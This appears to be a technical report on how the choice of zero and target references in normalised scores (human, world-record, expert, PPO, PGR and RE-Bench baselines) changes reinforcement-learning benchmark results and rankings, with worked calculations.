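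Most of the 2,427% figure comes from one game, James Bond, where DQN scored 34.0 points without SUFT and 363.0 with it. The table lists random play at 33.5 points, so DQN beat random play by 0.5 points without SUFT and by 329.5 with it, a ratio of 65,900%. In a mean over 32 games, that ratio contributes about 2,059 of the 2,427 percentage points.

The no-op score for random play in James Bond is 29.0, which differs from the zero reference used by 4.5 points. Changing the reference in this one game to 29.0 would reduce the game's ratio to 6,680% and the 32-game average to about 576% (own calculations), with no change in the agents' scores.

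Copying errors can also change results. Fan lists the random-play score for Battle Zone as 236 points, while Wang and colleagues list 2,360. In that game, the missing digit lowers the human-normalised score of GDI-H3, an agent Fan helped develop, from 2,360% to 2,230% (own calculation).

### World records as the target

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the human tester is the wrong standard for claims of superhuman play. In other games, researchers had tested their programs against champions or leading professionals. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol at Go. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the tester's scores with world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that collects them. They found records for 58 of the 61 Atari games they used, all except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis. Some records gave only a playing time or a distance, so they estimated the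 corresponding score.

On the usual human scale, these records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow's originally published scores have a median of roughly 200% and a mean of roughly 800%. When normalised against the records instead, the same scores have a median of 4.20% and a mean of 24.10%, and Rainbow beats the record in two games. Its results were lower still under the stricter test rules.

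The gap between the human tester's score and the world record varies widely from game to game. The scores in the first three columns below come from Toromanoff and colleagues, and I calculated the last two columns.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | World record | Record on the human scale | Tester on the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.34 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% | 85% |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 38 | 128% | 78% |
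| Private Eye | 34.49 | 69,571.3 | 101,800 | 146% | 68% |
| Seaquest | 88.2 | 42,054.7 | 999,999 | 2,383% | 4.2% |
| Alien | 211.9 | 7,127.7 | 251,916 | 3,640% | 2.7% |
| Atlantis | 22,188 | 29,028.1 | 10,604,840 | 154,700% | 0.06% |
| Video Pinball | 15,720.98 | 17,667.9 | 89,218,328 | 4,582,000% | 0.002% |

Video Pinball accounts for about 85% of the records' mean of 99,300%. The tester scored only 1,947 points more than random play there, so dividing by that gap greatly inflates the record's normalised score. Without this game, the mean is about 14,700%. Fan's table gives random play 0 points in Video Pinball, which would lower the mean over all the games to about 23,800%. The median of 4,400% is a much better guide to the distance between the tester and the records (own calculations).

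Rainbow's median of 4.2% on the record scale is low, but the tester's is only about 2.3% over the 54 games with both human scores (own calculation). Rainbow's low median is therefore consistent with the finding that it outplayed the tester in most games, since both were far from the best human scores.

Toromanoff and colleagues sorted results on the record scale into five classes: failing (below 1%), poor (below 10%), medium (below 50%), fair (below 100%) and superhuman (above 100%). They also built Rainbow-IQN, which combines Rainbow with a newer way of predicting the range of possible rewards. Its median score was 3.13%, and most of its results were poor or failing. The human tester's scores in Seaquest and Alien would also count as poor.

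### How long an episode may last

Most record holders had far more playing time than the agents. Researchers commonly end an Atari test episode after 30 minutes of play, and some end it after five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues note that such an agent scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

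The time limit also affects comparisons with the human tester. Suppose a tester playing Enduro, where random play scores 0, has to stop after five minutes. An agent that plays equally well but has 30 minutes would reach 600% of human performance (own calculation).

According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the time limit also hides differences between good agents. Rainbow and two other strong algorithms have almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three keep playing until time runs out. The small remaining differences are weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

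They therefore proposed removing the limit, or in practice setting it at 100 hours. Emulator faults can leave some games stuck. In Battle Zone, 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. To deal with this, their rules end an episode after five minutes without a reward.

The table shows how the time limit affected results on the record scale for agents trained under these rules.

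| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Without a limit, the difference between the two means grows from about 3 points to more than 6. Over half of the larger difference comes from Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours and Rainbow reached less than 1% of the record. Toromanoff and colleagues counted such endless games as 200% of the record. Averaged over 58 games, this adds about 3.4 points to Rainbow-IQN's mean (own calculation). A different cap would have added a different amount.

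Fan prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because it rewards agents that score quickly. Fan also objects that in some games, such as Kangaroo, an agent can repeat the same loop forever. The five-minute rule doesn't stop this if each loop earns a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues themselves found such loops in several games, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, objected to the record scale because the records come from hours of play, whereas researchers test agents for 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues agree that many records would be out of reach in half an hour, but see this as a reason to lift the time limit. Most published results come from time-limited tests, however, so putting them on the record scale compares scores from unequal playing times. An agent could score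 points faster than the record holder and still have a normalised score far below 100%.

Even without the limit, a world record is the best single game anyone has submitted, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes.

### Agent57 and its successors

In 2020, Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Agent57 in a paper subtitled *Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*. They claimed that it scored above the human baseline in all 57 games, using the human-normalised score.

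They also used a capped version, in which any score above 100% counts as 100% and any negative score counts as 0%. The capped mean reaches 100% only if the agent at least matches the tester in every game, so a very high score in one game cannot make up for a failure in another. The cap also removes information about how far an agent exceeds the tester.

Fan disputes that an agent is superhuman if it beats the human tester on every game. With scores normalised by human world records, Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 125.92%, and GDI-H3 has a mean of 154.27%. With scores normalised by the tester's results instead, GDI-H3 has a mean of 9,621% and a median of 1,146%.

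Both means on the record scale are above 100%, yet Fan counted at least 35 world records that the leading algorithms had not broken. A few very high scores raise the mean. In James Bond, GDI-H3 scored 620,780 points against a record of 45,550, or about 1,364% on the record scale. This one game adds about 24 percentage points to GDI-H3's mean over 57 games (own calculation, using Toromanoff and colleagues' record).

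The choice of target can also reverse a ranking. Fan reports that MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, has a much higher median score than GDI-H3 on the human scale but a lower one on the record scale. Fan recommends the record scale, on which GDI-H3 does better, so readers should look at both results.

Fan adds that a superhuman agent should learn efficiently. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, or about 52.7 years of continuous play, while GDI-H3 used 200 million, or about 38 days. Neither scale accounts for training time.

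These figures date from 2021. The raw scores published for ULD, a 2026 agent, allow a rough comparison on both scales (calculated for this report using Wang and colleagues' random-play scores).

| Game | ULD's raw score | Human scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17 | 107% | 90% |
| Freeway | 32 | 108% | 84% |
| Atlantis | 556,845 | 3,363% | 5.1% |

### What each target lets a reader conclude

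A human-normalised score above 100% means that an agent scored more on average than a tester who had practised briefly. If the two had similar starting positions and playing times, a score above 100% in a single game supports the claim that the agent plays that game better than a novice, but not that it plays better than every human. The scale is most useful for agents still learning the basics. In Alien, for example, the dueling network's lead over double DQN is about 10 percentage points on the human scale but only 0.3 on the record scale (own calculation).

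A record-normalised score above 100% supports a much stronger claim than a human-normalised one, because the agent's average is higher than the best recorded human score. A score below 100% is harder to interpret, because the agent may play worse than the record holder or may have had less time to play. In games where a good player can survive indefinitely, the difference in time can account for much of the shortfall.

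The record can also be the highest possible score. In Pong, 100% means the agent won every rally. Seven of the records Toromanoff and colleagues list are 999,999 or 1,000,000 points, probably because of the number of digits in the games' score displays. GDI-H3 scored 1,000,000 in Seaquest, where the record is 999,999. That is 2,382% of human performance but barely more than 100% of the record, and the record scale could not show whether another agent had played better.

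## Using a trained model's score as the target

A person can play an Atari game with a joystick, but in many other suites an action is a list of forces for a simulated robot's joints, which nobody can supply by hand many times a second. So researchers using these suites usually take the target reference from a trained agent.

A trained model's score depends on chance and on the settings of the training run. It is also specific to one version of the simulator, and later algorithms may surpass it. Any of these can change a normalised score even when the agent being tested plays exactly as before.

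### D4RL's scale from random to expert

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without trying out its own actions. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides a suite of such datasets, along with simulators for testing the trained agents. Its scores follow the usual formula, multiplied by 100, with random play as the zero reference and an expert as the target reference.

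The random score is the average score over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. The expert varies by task group.

| Tasks | What scores 100 |
|---|---|
| Maze2D (steering a ball through a maze), Flow (traffic control) | The hand-designed controller that collected the data |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze), FrankaKitchen (a robot arm in a kitchen), CARLA (driving) | An estimate of the highest possible score |
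| Adroit (a robot hand) | An agent that first imitated people and then improved by reinforcement learning |
| Gym-MuJoCo (hopping, walking and running robots) | An agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions |

The only reward in AntMaze is a 1 for reaching the goal, so a score of 90 means that the agent succeeds in about nine attempts out of ten. In Gym-MuJoCo, the same score means that the agent performs nearly as well as one particular soft actor-critic agent, and it does not measure how much better a robot could run.

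*Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists the constants for the robot hand, and D4RL's published code contains those for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Task | Random | Expert | Raw points per point on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | 124.2 |
| Pen | 96.26 | 3,076.83 | 29.8 |
| Door | −56.51 | 2,880.57 | 29.4 |
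| Relocate | −6.43 | 4,233.88 | 42.4 |
| Hammer | −274.86 | 12,794.13 | 130.7 |

All datasets for the same robot share one pair of normalisation constants. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five HalfCheetah datasets, recorded from agents of different quality, so an error in the target score of 12,135.0 would affect all five results.

Agents have overtaken the expert in some of these tasks. The 2026 paper compares its method, CPQL, with eight others, including behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. On the expert data, behaviour cloning scores 107.7 for the Hopper robot and 106.7 for Walker2d, while CPQL reaches 112.0 and 114.1. When agents practised in the simulator after offline training, the best Walker2d result rose to 128.6.

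In Relocate, where the hand has to pick up a ball and move it, none of the nine methods scored above 0.2 after learning from human demonstrations. Fu and colleagues supplied only 25 demonstrations, so the low scores partly reflect the small dataset. Even so, a score of 100 is far above every method's result in this task and below the result of plain imitation in another.

D4RL also uses "expert" for both a dataset and the target in the formula, and the two can differ. The 2026 paper found that the recorded episodes in HalfCheetah's expert dataset have a normalised score of about 85, compared with about 100 for Hopper and Walker2d. CPQL's score of 98.0 on the HalfCheetah dataset is slightly below the target of 100, but it is about 115% of the score of the episodes it learned from (own calculation).

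### TD3 as the expert

In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced an algorithm of the same name and tested it on six MuJoCo robots, with five training runs for each. Their "expert-normalised score" uses random play as the zero reference and TD3, a 2018 algorithm for continuous actions, as the target reference.

The TD3 scores come from a 2022 paper on a software library rather than new training runs, and the random scores come from a 2025 paper on a different algorithm. For Swimmer, the random score is set to 0 because random play scores almost nothing there.

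Replacing a small random score r with 0 changes the normalised score from (a − r)/(t − r) to a/t, where a is the agent's score and t is the target score. The difference is r(t − a) / [t(t − r)], which is zero when the agent matches the target. If random play scored 2 points, TD3 100 and an agent 50, the agent's normalised score would rise from 0.490 to 0.500, which would raise its mean over six tasks by 0.002 (own calculation). The shortcut is therefore harmless as long as the random score is small compared with TD3's.

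The TD3 scores matter more. If random play scores close to 0 and the TD3 score for a task is 10% too low, every agent's normalised score in that task is about 11% too high. This affects any claim that an agent has reached expert level, though the order of the agents within the task stays the same. ANO's median was 1.008, just above TD3, but it would have been about 0.998 if the TD3 scores had been 1% higher (own calculation).

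Zhang and colleagues also report interquartile means, the average of the middle half of all runs. ANO scored 0.930, compared with 0.925 for SPO and 0.919 for PPO, two rival algorithms. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at 0.88 to 0.99 for ANO, 0.85 to 0.98 for SPO and 0.84 to 0.98 for PPO. These intervals were calculated by resampling the three algorithms' runs, with the TD3 scores taken as exact, although those scores are also averages over a limited number of runs.

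Agarwal and colleagues list several reasons why runs differ, including random starting parameters, exploratory choices during learning and small inconsistencies in graphics processors. They found that most papers rely on three to ten runs. An average over so few runs can be very uncertain. In the 2026 D4RL paper, one method that learned first from random Hopper data and then in the simulator averaged 33.7 over five runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 34.9. If another paper used this method as its expert, the target could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to 69.

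Tuning can change the target just as much. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.0003 to 0.001, PPO's interquartile mean fell from 0.919 to 0.418, while ANO's fell only from 0.930 to 0.923. ANO's original score of 0.930 would be about 101% of expert level if the target were the well-tuned PPO, and about 223% if it were the badly tuned PPO (own rough calculation, treating each interquartile mean as a single score).

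The target and the agent also need the same rule for turning a training run into one score. Zhang and colleagues average over the last 2% of training. Averaging over the whole run instead lowers ANO's interquartile mean to 0.533, because it includes early episodes, when the agent is still unskilled. By the same rough arithmetic, ANO's end-of-training score would be 174% of its whole-run score.

Agarwal and colleagues found that Atari papers had compared scores computed under different evaluation rules. The paper on the agent CURL used a rule based on the maximum score, while others reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to an older agent, DER, it scored far above CURL's published results, so DER was probably the better agent. When a normalised score takes its target from another paper, the same mismatch can go unnoticed in the denominator.

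### The best and worst episodes in a dataset

In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) take both references from recorded data for tasks in which several agents jointly control one robot, each moving some of its joints. The zero reference is the lowest episode score in the Medium-Replay dataset, which has the poorest quality, and the target is the highest episode score in the Expert dataset.

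| Task | Zero reference | Target reference | Reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ant | 895.37 | 2,124.15 | 1,228.78 |
| 3hopper | 70.75 | 3,762.68 | 3,691.93 |
| 6halfcheetah | −198.76 | 3,866.08 | 4,064.84 |

A fourth task, Spread, uses 159.8 and 516.8, which the researchers took from earlier papers.

In 2ant, the zero reference is 42% of the target, which makes percentage gains look larger. A team that improves from 1,141 to 1,387 points doubles its normalised score from 0.2 to 0.4, although its raw score rises by only 22% (own calculation). The zero reference also doesn't represent a fixed level of skill, since it depends on how badly one recorded episode happened to go.

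The highest expert episode is a demanding target because the formula compares it with an agent's average score. An agent that plays exactly like the expert will therefore normally score below 1. The gap depends partly on the size of the dataset, since the highest score tends to rise as more episodes are included. If the expert's scores in 2ant followed a bell curve with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 50, the best of 100 episodes would average about 2,125, and the best of 10,000 about 2,193. An agent as good as the expert would score 0.90 with the smaller dataset and 0.85 with the larger one (own calculation).

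Using the average score of the expert episodes would avoid both problems. An agent equal to the expert would then score 1, and a larger dataset would make the target more precise instead of higher.

### Fixed thresholds instead of a trained expert

A suite's designers can also choose the target. In the DeepMind Control suite, an episode can earn at most 1,000 points, so Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, divide every score by 1,000. For HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, they divide each score by the success score that comes with the task.

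Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of threshold for HumanoidBench in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, but subtract the random score first. Both papers include a crawling task for a humanoid with robot hands, where random play scores 278.9 and the threshold is 800. An agent that scores 539 would have a normalised score of 0.67 by Nauman and colleagues' method and 0.50 by Korniak and colleagues'. Random play would have a normalised score of 0.35 by the first method and 0 by the second (own calculations).

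Subtracting the random score can also make an agent look close to success before it scores above zero. In a task that involves a package, random play scores −10,040.9 and the success threshold is 1,500, so an agent that ends an episode with 0 points is 87% of the way to success on this scale (own calculation). Most of the range measures how well the agent avoids large penalties, and only the last 13% covers positive scores.

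A fixed threshold doesn't vary between training runs and can stay the same for years, but it reflects somebody's judgement about what counts as success. A trained expert's score is at least known to be achievable.

### PPO-normalised scores on Procgen

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Many methods for Procgen, the suite of 16 procedurally generated games, extend PPO, so their papers often reported each agent's score divided by PPO's. This ratio shows the gain over PPO directly, but it becomes very large in any game where PPO scores close to 0.

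Agarwal and colleagues found that PPO-normalised scores on Procgen tend to be heavy-tailed, with most values close together and a few extremely high, so the mean depends heavily on those few games. They recommended normalising by the estimated minimum and maximum scores for each game instead.

In a hypothetical example, PPO scores 2 points in Dodgeball and 8 in CoinRun, while a new agent scores 6 and 9. The new agent's PPO-normalised scores are 300% and 112.5%, so its gain over PPO looks 16 times as large in Dodgeball as in CoinRun. With Procgen's minimum and maximum constants, the gains over PPO are similar, from 0.03 to 0.26 in Dodgeball and from 0.60 to 0.80 in CoinRun (own calculations).

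The fixed constants also let readers compare papers that trained PPO differently. If one team's PPO scores 2 points in Dodgeball and another's scores 3, a new agent that scores 6 gets 300% of PPO's score in the first paper and 200% in the second. Normalising with the fixed minimum and maximum gives the agent the same score in both papers. However, two of the constants, the maximums for StarPilot and FruitBot, are themselves trained models' scores.

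### Safety Gym and the reckless reference

Some environments return a cost as well as a reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of such environments. Its simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, and incur a cost when they touch hazards or fragile objects. The agent should maximise its reward while keeping its average cost per episode below a limit, which was 25 in the paper's experiments.

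Ray and colleagues scale three quantities by the results of a PPO agent that ignores the cost:

- return: the agent's reward per episode divided by PPO's;
- constraint violation: the agent's cost per episode above the limit, divided by PPO's cost above the limit;
- cost rate: the agent's average cost per step over the whole of training, divided by PPO's.

An agent that stays within the limit has a constraint violation of 0. With C for the agent's cost per episode, C_PPO for PPO's and d for the limit, the formula is

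violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d),

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.

A PPO agent with a higher return sets a harder standard for return, while one with a higher cost sets an easier standard for cost. The table compares an agent with a cost of 40 per episode, 15 above the limit, with three possible PPO agents (own example).

| PPO's cost per episode | PPO's excess over the limit | The agent's normalised violation |
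|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 | 5.00 |
| 55 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 85 | 60 | 0.25 |

The agent's own cost is the same in all three rows. A paper could report that the agent removes half of the excess cost if it used the PPO agent with a cost of 55 as the reference, or three quarters if it used the PPO agent with the highest cost. Measured against the PPO agent with the lowest cost, the agent's excess cost would be five times as high as PPO's, even though PPO ignores safety.

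The normalised cost rate changes in the same way, but less, because its formula does not subtract the limit. An agent with a cost of 0.040 per step has a normalised cost rate of 0.73 if PPO's cost is 0.055 per step, and 0.47 if PPO's is 0.085.

A PPO agent that takes more risks may also earn more reward. If the agent in the example earns 15 points, and PPO becomes more reckless and raises its reward from 20 to 25, the agent's normalised return falls from 0.75 to 0.60 (own calculations). The agent then appears both safer and less capable than before.

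Retraining PPO for each new paper would therefore make safety results hard to compare. Using one published set of PPO results keeps the scale fixed, but readers still need the raw cost and the limit. The agent in the example exceeds its limit by 60%, yet its normalised violation of 0.25 may sound acceptable.

### Performance gap recovered

Language-model researchers use the same fraction under another name. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

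The experiment needs three models for each task. The researchers first train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy, which is the floor. This model then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its accuracy is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

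A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. PGR is the normalised score with the weak model as the zero reference and the fully supervised strong model as the target.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a weaker, GPT-2-level model. They added a term to the training objective that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers, even when the weaker model's labels disagreed. GPT-4 trained this way typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

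All three numbers in the formula come from training runs, so careless tuning can affect any of them. A poorly tuned ceiling model makes the denominator smaller and the PGR higher. Researchers who work on their weak-to-strong method for weeks but train the ceiling once with standard settings will tend to overstate how much of the gap the method recovers. PGR can exceed 1 if the ceiling is low enough.

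### RE-Bench's starting and expert solutions

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, measures how well AI agents do machine-learning research. It has seven tasks, such as making a program run faster or a model predict text more accurately. Each task comes with a working but mediocre starting solution, which scores 0, and a reference solution by an expert, which scores 1.

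RE-Bench's target is a program that a person wrote, so its scores depend on how much time and skill went into that program, whereas D4RL's depend on a training algorithm. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours each. Of these, 82% improved on the starting solution and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. A score of 1 is therefore better than most experts managed in that time, and an agent that scores 0.7 may still have done better than a typical expert.

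For several tasks, the benchmark takes the logarithm of the result before normalising it. In an example made up for this report, a program takes 4 seconds at the start, 1 second in the reference solution and 2 seconds after an agent's changes. The agent scores 0.67 on the ordinary scale and 0.50 on the logarithmic one.

### When the gap is small or uncertain

When the floor and ceiling are close together, a small change in the ceiling can greatly change PGR and RE-Bench scores. With a floor of 60, a score of 63 and a ceiling of 64, the normalised score is 3/4, or 75%. Raising the ceiling by two points, to 66, lowers it to 3/6, or 50%.

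The next table shows how the 75% changes if one of the three numbers moves by a single point (own calculations).

| Number that changes | One point lower | One point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 60 | 80% | 67% |
| Score of 63 | 50% | 100% |
| Ceiling of 64 | 100% | 60% |

Let z be the fraction and G the gap between floor and ceiling. A small error e in the ceiling changes z by about −ze/G, the same error in the floor changes it by about −(1 − z)e/G, and the same error in the score changes it by e/G. Errors in the ceiling therefore matter most for methods that appear to recover a lot, and errors in the floor for methods that appear to recover little. All three effects shrink as the gap widens. With a floor of 20 instead of 60, the ceilings of 64 and 66 would give 98% and 93%, a difference of about 4 percentage points before rounding.

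An uncertainty of two points is common. On a test with 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of about three points in either direction. In the example, a ceiling at the low end of that interval, 61, would give a PGR of 300%, and one at the high end, 67, would give 43%. Testing all three models on the same questions reduces the problem, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores together, but it doesn't help with differences between training runs.

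Random errors in the ceiling also push the average fraction upwards. If the true ceiling is 65, the correct result is 60%. If half the experiments measure the ceiling as 64 and half as 66, their results are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. The ceiling measurements are right on average, but underestimating the ceiling raises the fraction more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

A confidence interval for the fraction of the gap recovered should include the uncertainty in the floor, the score and the ceiling. One way to do this is to draw a random sample of runs for each of the three, recalculate the fraction, and repeat thousands of times. If the ceiling falls below the floor in a noticeable share of the samples, the experiment hasn't established that there is a gap to recover, and the raw scores are more informative than any percentage.

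## How averaging turns the reference into a weight

Papers that test two algorithms on dozens of games usually report one average score for each algorithm. Changing the references for a single game can change which algorithm has the higher average, because a smaller gap between the target and the zero reference gives that game more weight. It doesn't change which algorithm did better in that game, as long as the target stays above the zero reference.

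### The weight inside a mean

Let a_i and b_i be the raw scores of algorithms A and B in environment i, and let r_i and t_i be the zero and target references there. Over n environments, the difference between the two mean normalised scores is

mean_A − mean_B = (1/n) Σ [(a_i − r_i)/(t_i − r_i) − (b_i − r_i)/(t_i − r_i)] = (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)/(t_i − r_i).

When one normalised score is subtracted from another, the zero reference r_i cancels in the numerator and remains only in the reference gap, t_i − r_i. Each raw lead a_i − b_i is therefore multiplied by 1/(t_i − r_i) in the average, so halving a game's gap doubles that game's influence on the comparison.

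Wang and colleagues report a mean human-normalised score of 373.1% for the dueling network and 307.3% for double DQN over 57 games with no-op starts. Atlantis alone accounts for 30 of the 65.8 percentage points between them. The dueling network scored 276,516 points more than double DQN in that game, where the human and random reference scores are only 16,178 points apart. Toromanoff and colleagues measured a higher random score in Atlantis, which would narrow that gap to 6,840 points. Atlantis would then account for 71 percentage points, and the dueling network's total lead would grow to 107 (own calculations).

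Changing the target can also reverse the algorithms' ranking. The next table (own calculations) compares the same two algorithms in four games, first with the human tester as the target and then with the world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected. A positive number means the dueling network did better.

| Game | Lead in raw points | Human gap | Lead on the human scale | Record gap | Lead on the record scale |
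|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +0.1 | 35.3 | +0.3 points | 41.7 | +0.2 points |
| Freeway | −33.3 | 29.6 | −112.5 points | 38.0 | −87.6 points |
| Seaquest | +33,801.5 | 41,986.3 | +80.5 points | 999,930.6 | +3.4 points |
| Atlantis | +276,516.0 | 16,178.1 | +1,709.2 points | 10,591,990.0 | +2.6 points |
| Mean of the four | | | +419.4 points | | −20.4 points |

Atlantis determines the outcome of the comparison on the human scale, and Freeway determines it on the record scale. The tester scored close to the record in Freeway but less than 1% of it in Atlantis, so using the record instead of the tester's score as the reference barely changes Freeway's weight but divides Atlantis's by about 650.

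If A beats B in every game, every term in the sum is positive, so A stays ahead under any choice of references. If each algorithm wins at least one game, the choice of references can put either one ahead, because a game with a small enough gap between its references can outweigh all the others. The dueling network beat double DQN in 46 of the 57 games, so even its lead depends on the references.

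The make-up of the suite adds a second weight. Jordan and colleagues write the average with a weight q_i for each environment, and they warn that a suite with many slight variants of one environment weights that environment more heavily than the rest. In the comparison of A and B, the full weight on a raw point in environment i is q_i/(t_i − r_i). Setting every q_i to 1/n makes the normalised scores count equally, but the raw points count equally only if the gap t_i − r_i is the same in every environment. The DeepMind Control suite comes close to that case, since researchers divide every score by 1,000.

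Many papers report the ratio of the two means instead of their difference. By that measure, the dueling network is 21% better than double DQN. The denominator is double DQN's average gain over random play, so the zero reference affects the result directly as well as through the gaps.

### Two games and four answers

The order changes easily, as a made-up example shows. Suppose A gains 2 points over random play in the first game and 10 in the second, while B gains 4 and 6. The table shows these gains divided by four different pairs of reference gaps.

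| Reference gaps | A's mean | B's mean | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own gains (2 and 10) | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |
| B's own gains (4 and 6) | 1.08 | 1.00 | A |
| A third party's gains (1 and 10) | 1.50 | 2.30 | B |
| A third party's gains (10 and 1) | 5.10 | 3.20 | A |

B leads by 2 points in the first game and A leads by 4 in the second. Which algorithm has the higher mean normalised score therefore depends on the ratio of the two games' normalising gaps, which neither algorithm affects. A has the higher mean if the second gap is less than twice the first, and B does if it is more than twice.

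In the table, each algorithm loses when its own scores are set at 100%. They could not both win under this rule, because for positive numbers the mean of the ratios a/b multiplied by the mean of the ratios b/a is always at least 1, so the two means cannot both be below 1. A paper that sets its rival at 100% in every game therefore reports an advantage for its own algorithm that is at least as large as if it had set its own algorithm at 100%, and usually larger.

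### Why the geometric mean keeps the order

Computer engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they compared machines by dividing each machine's running times by those of a reference machine. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace warn that taking the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommend the geometric mean. Jordan and colleagues apply the warning to reinforcement learning, writing that when researchers average ratios of two algorithms' scores, changing the algorithm in the denominator can change the ranking.

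The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For normalised scores, it equals

(product of the agent's gains)^(1/n) / (product of the reference gaps)^(1/n).

Every agent has the same denominator, so it cancels when one agent's geometric mean is divided by another's. In the example, A's gains multiply to 20 and B's to 24, so B's geometric mean is √(24/20) = 1.095 times A's for all four pairs of gaps.

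Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He based this objection on an example from Fleming and Wallace, in which program 1 makes up 60% of a computer's work and program 2 makes up 40%.

| Running time | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
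| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest to finish the work, yet it has the best geometric mean. Smith's criticism shows that consistency doesn't make an average meaningful. Smith's remedy is to add up the times first and then normalise the total. This works for running times because a second counts the same in every program. It doesn't work for Atari scores, because a point in Pong isn't equivalent to a point in Atlantis, and the total would consist almost entirely of Atlantis points.

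The geometric mean removes the target from a comparison but keeps the zero reference, because gains are still measured from random play. It also counts equal proportional changes equally, however small the gains are. The dueling network's gain in Asteroids was 136 times double DQN's (2,118.6 points against 15.6), and its gain in Seaquest was 3 times as large. Asteroids would therefore count more than four times as much as Seaquest in a geometric mean, although the dueling network still scored far below the tester in Asteroids and above the tester in Seaquest (own calculations).

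Zero and negative gains are a worse problem for the geometric mean. The dueling network scored 0 in Freeway, as random play did, so its geometric mean over the suite is 0 however well it plays the other 56 games. Double DQN's mean is also 0 because it never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. The original DQN did worse than random play in Pitfall, so its gain there is negative. One negative gain reverses the sign of the product, and a second would reverse it back.

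Researchers could replace such gains with a small positive number, but the choice of that number would then affect the result, as the choice of reference does. Counting the dueling network's Freeway result as 0.1% of human performance instead of 1% would lower its geometric mean relative to double DQN's by 4% (own calculation). Jordan and colleagues add that the geometric mean fixes the arbitrary ordering but none of the other faults they find in ratios.

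### Video Pinball

In the published averages for the dueling network, one reference score decides the order of the agents. In Wang and colleagues' table for no-op starts, random play scores 16,256.9 points in Video Pinball and the human tester scores 17,667.9, a gap of 1,411. Double DQN scored 309,941.9 and the dueling network 98,209.5. Normalised by this gap, their scores are 20,814% and 5,808%.

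Wang and colleagues instead set the random score in Video Pinball to 0, which widens the gap to 17,667.9 and lowers the two scores to 1,754% and 556%. The next table gives the mean over all 57 games with each random score. The first column comes from their paper, and the second was calculated for this report.

| Algorithm | Mean with random play set to 0 | Mean with random play at 16,256.9 |
|---|---|---|
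| DQN | 227.9% | 433% |
| Double DQN | 307.3% | 642% |
| Dueling network | 373.1% | 465% |

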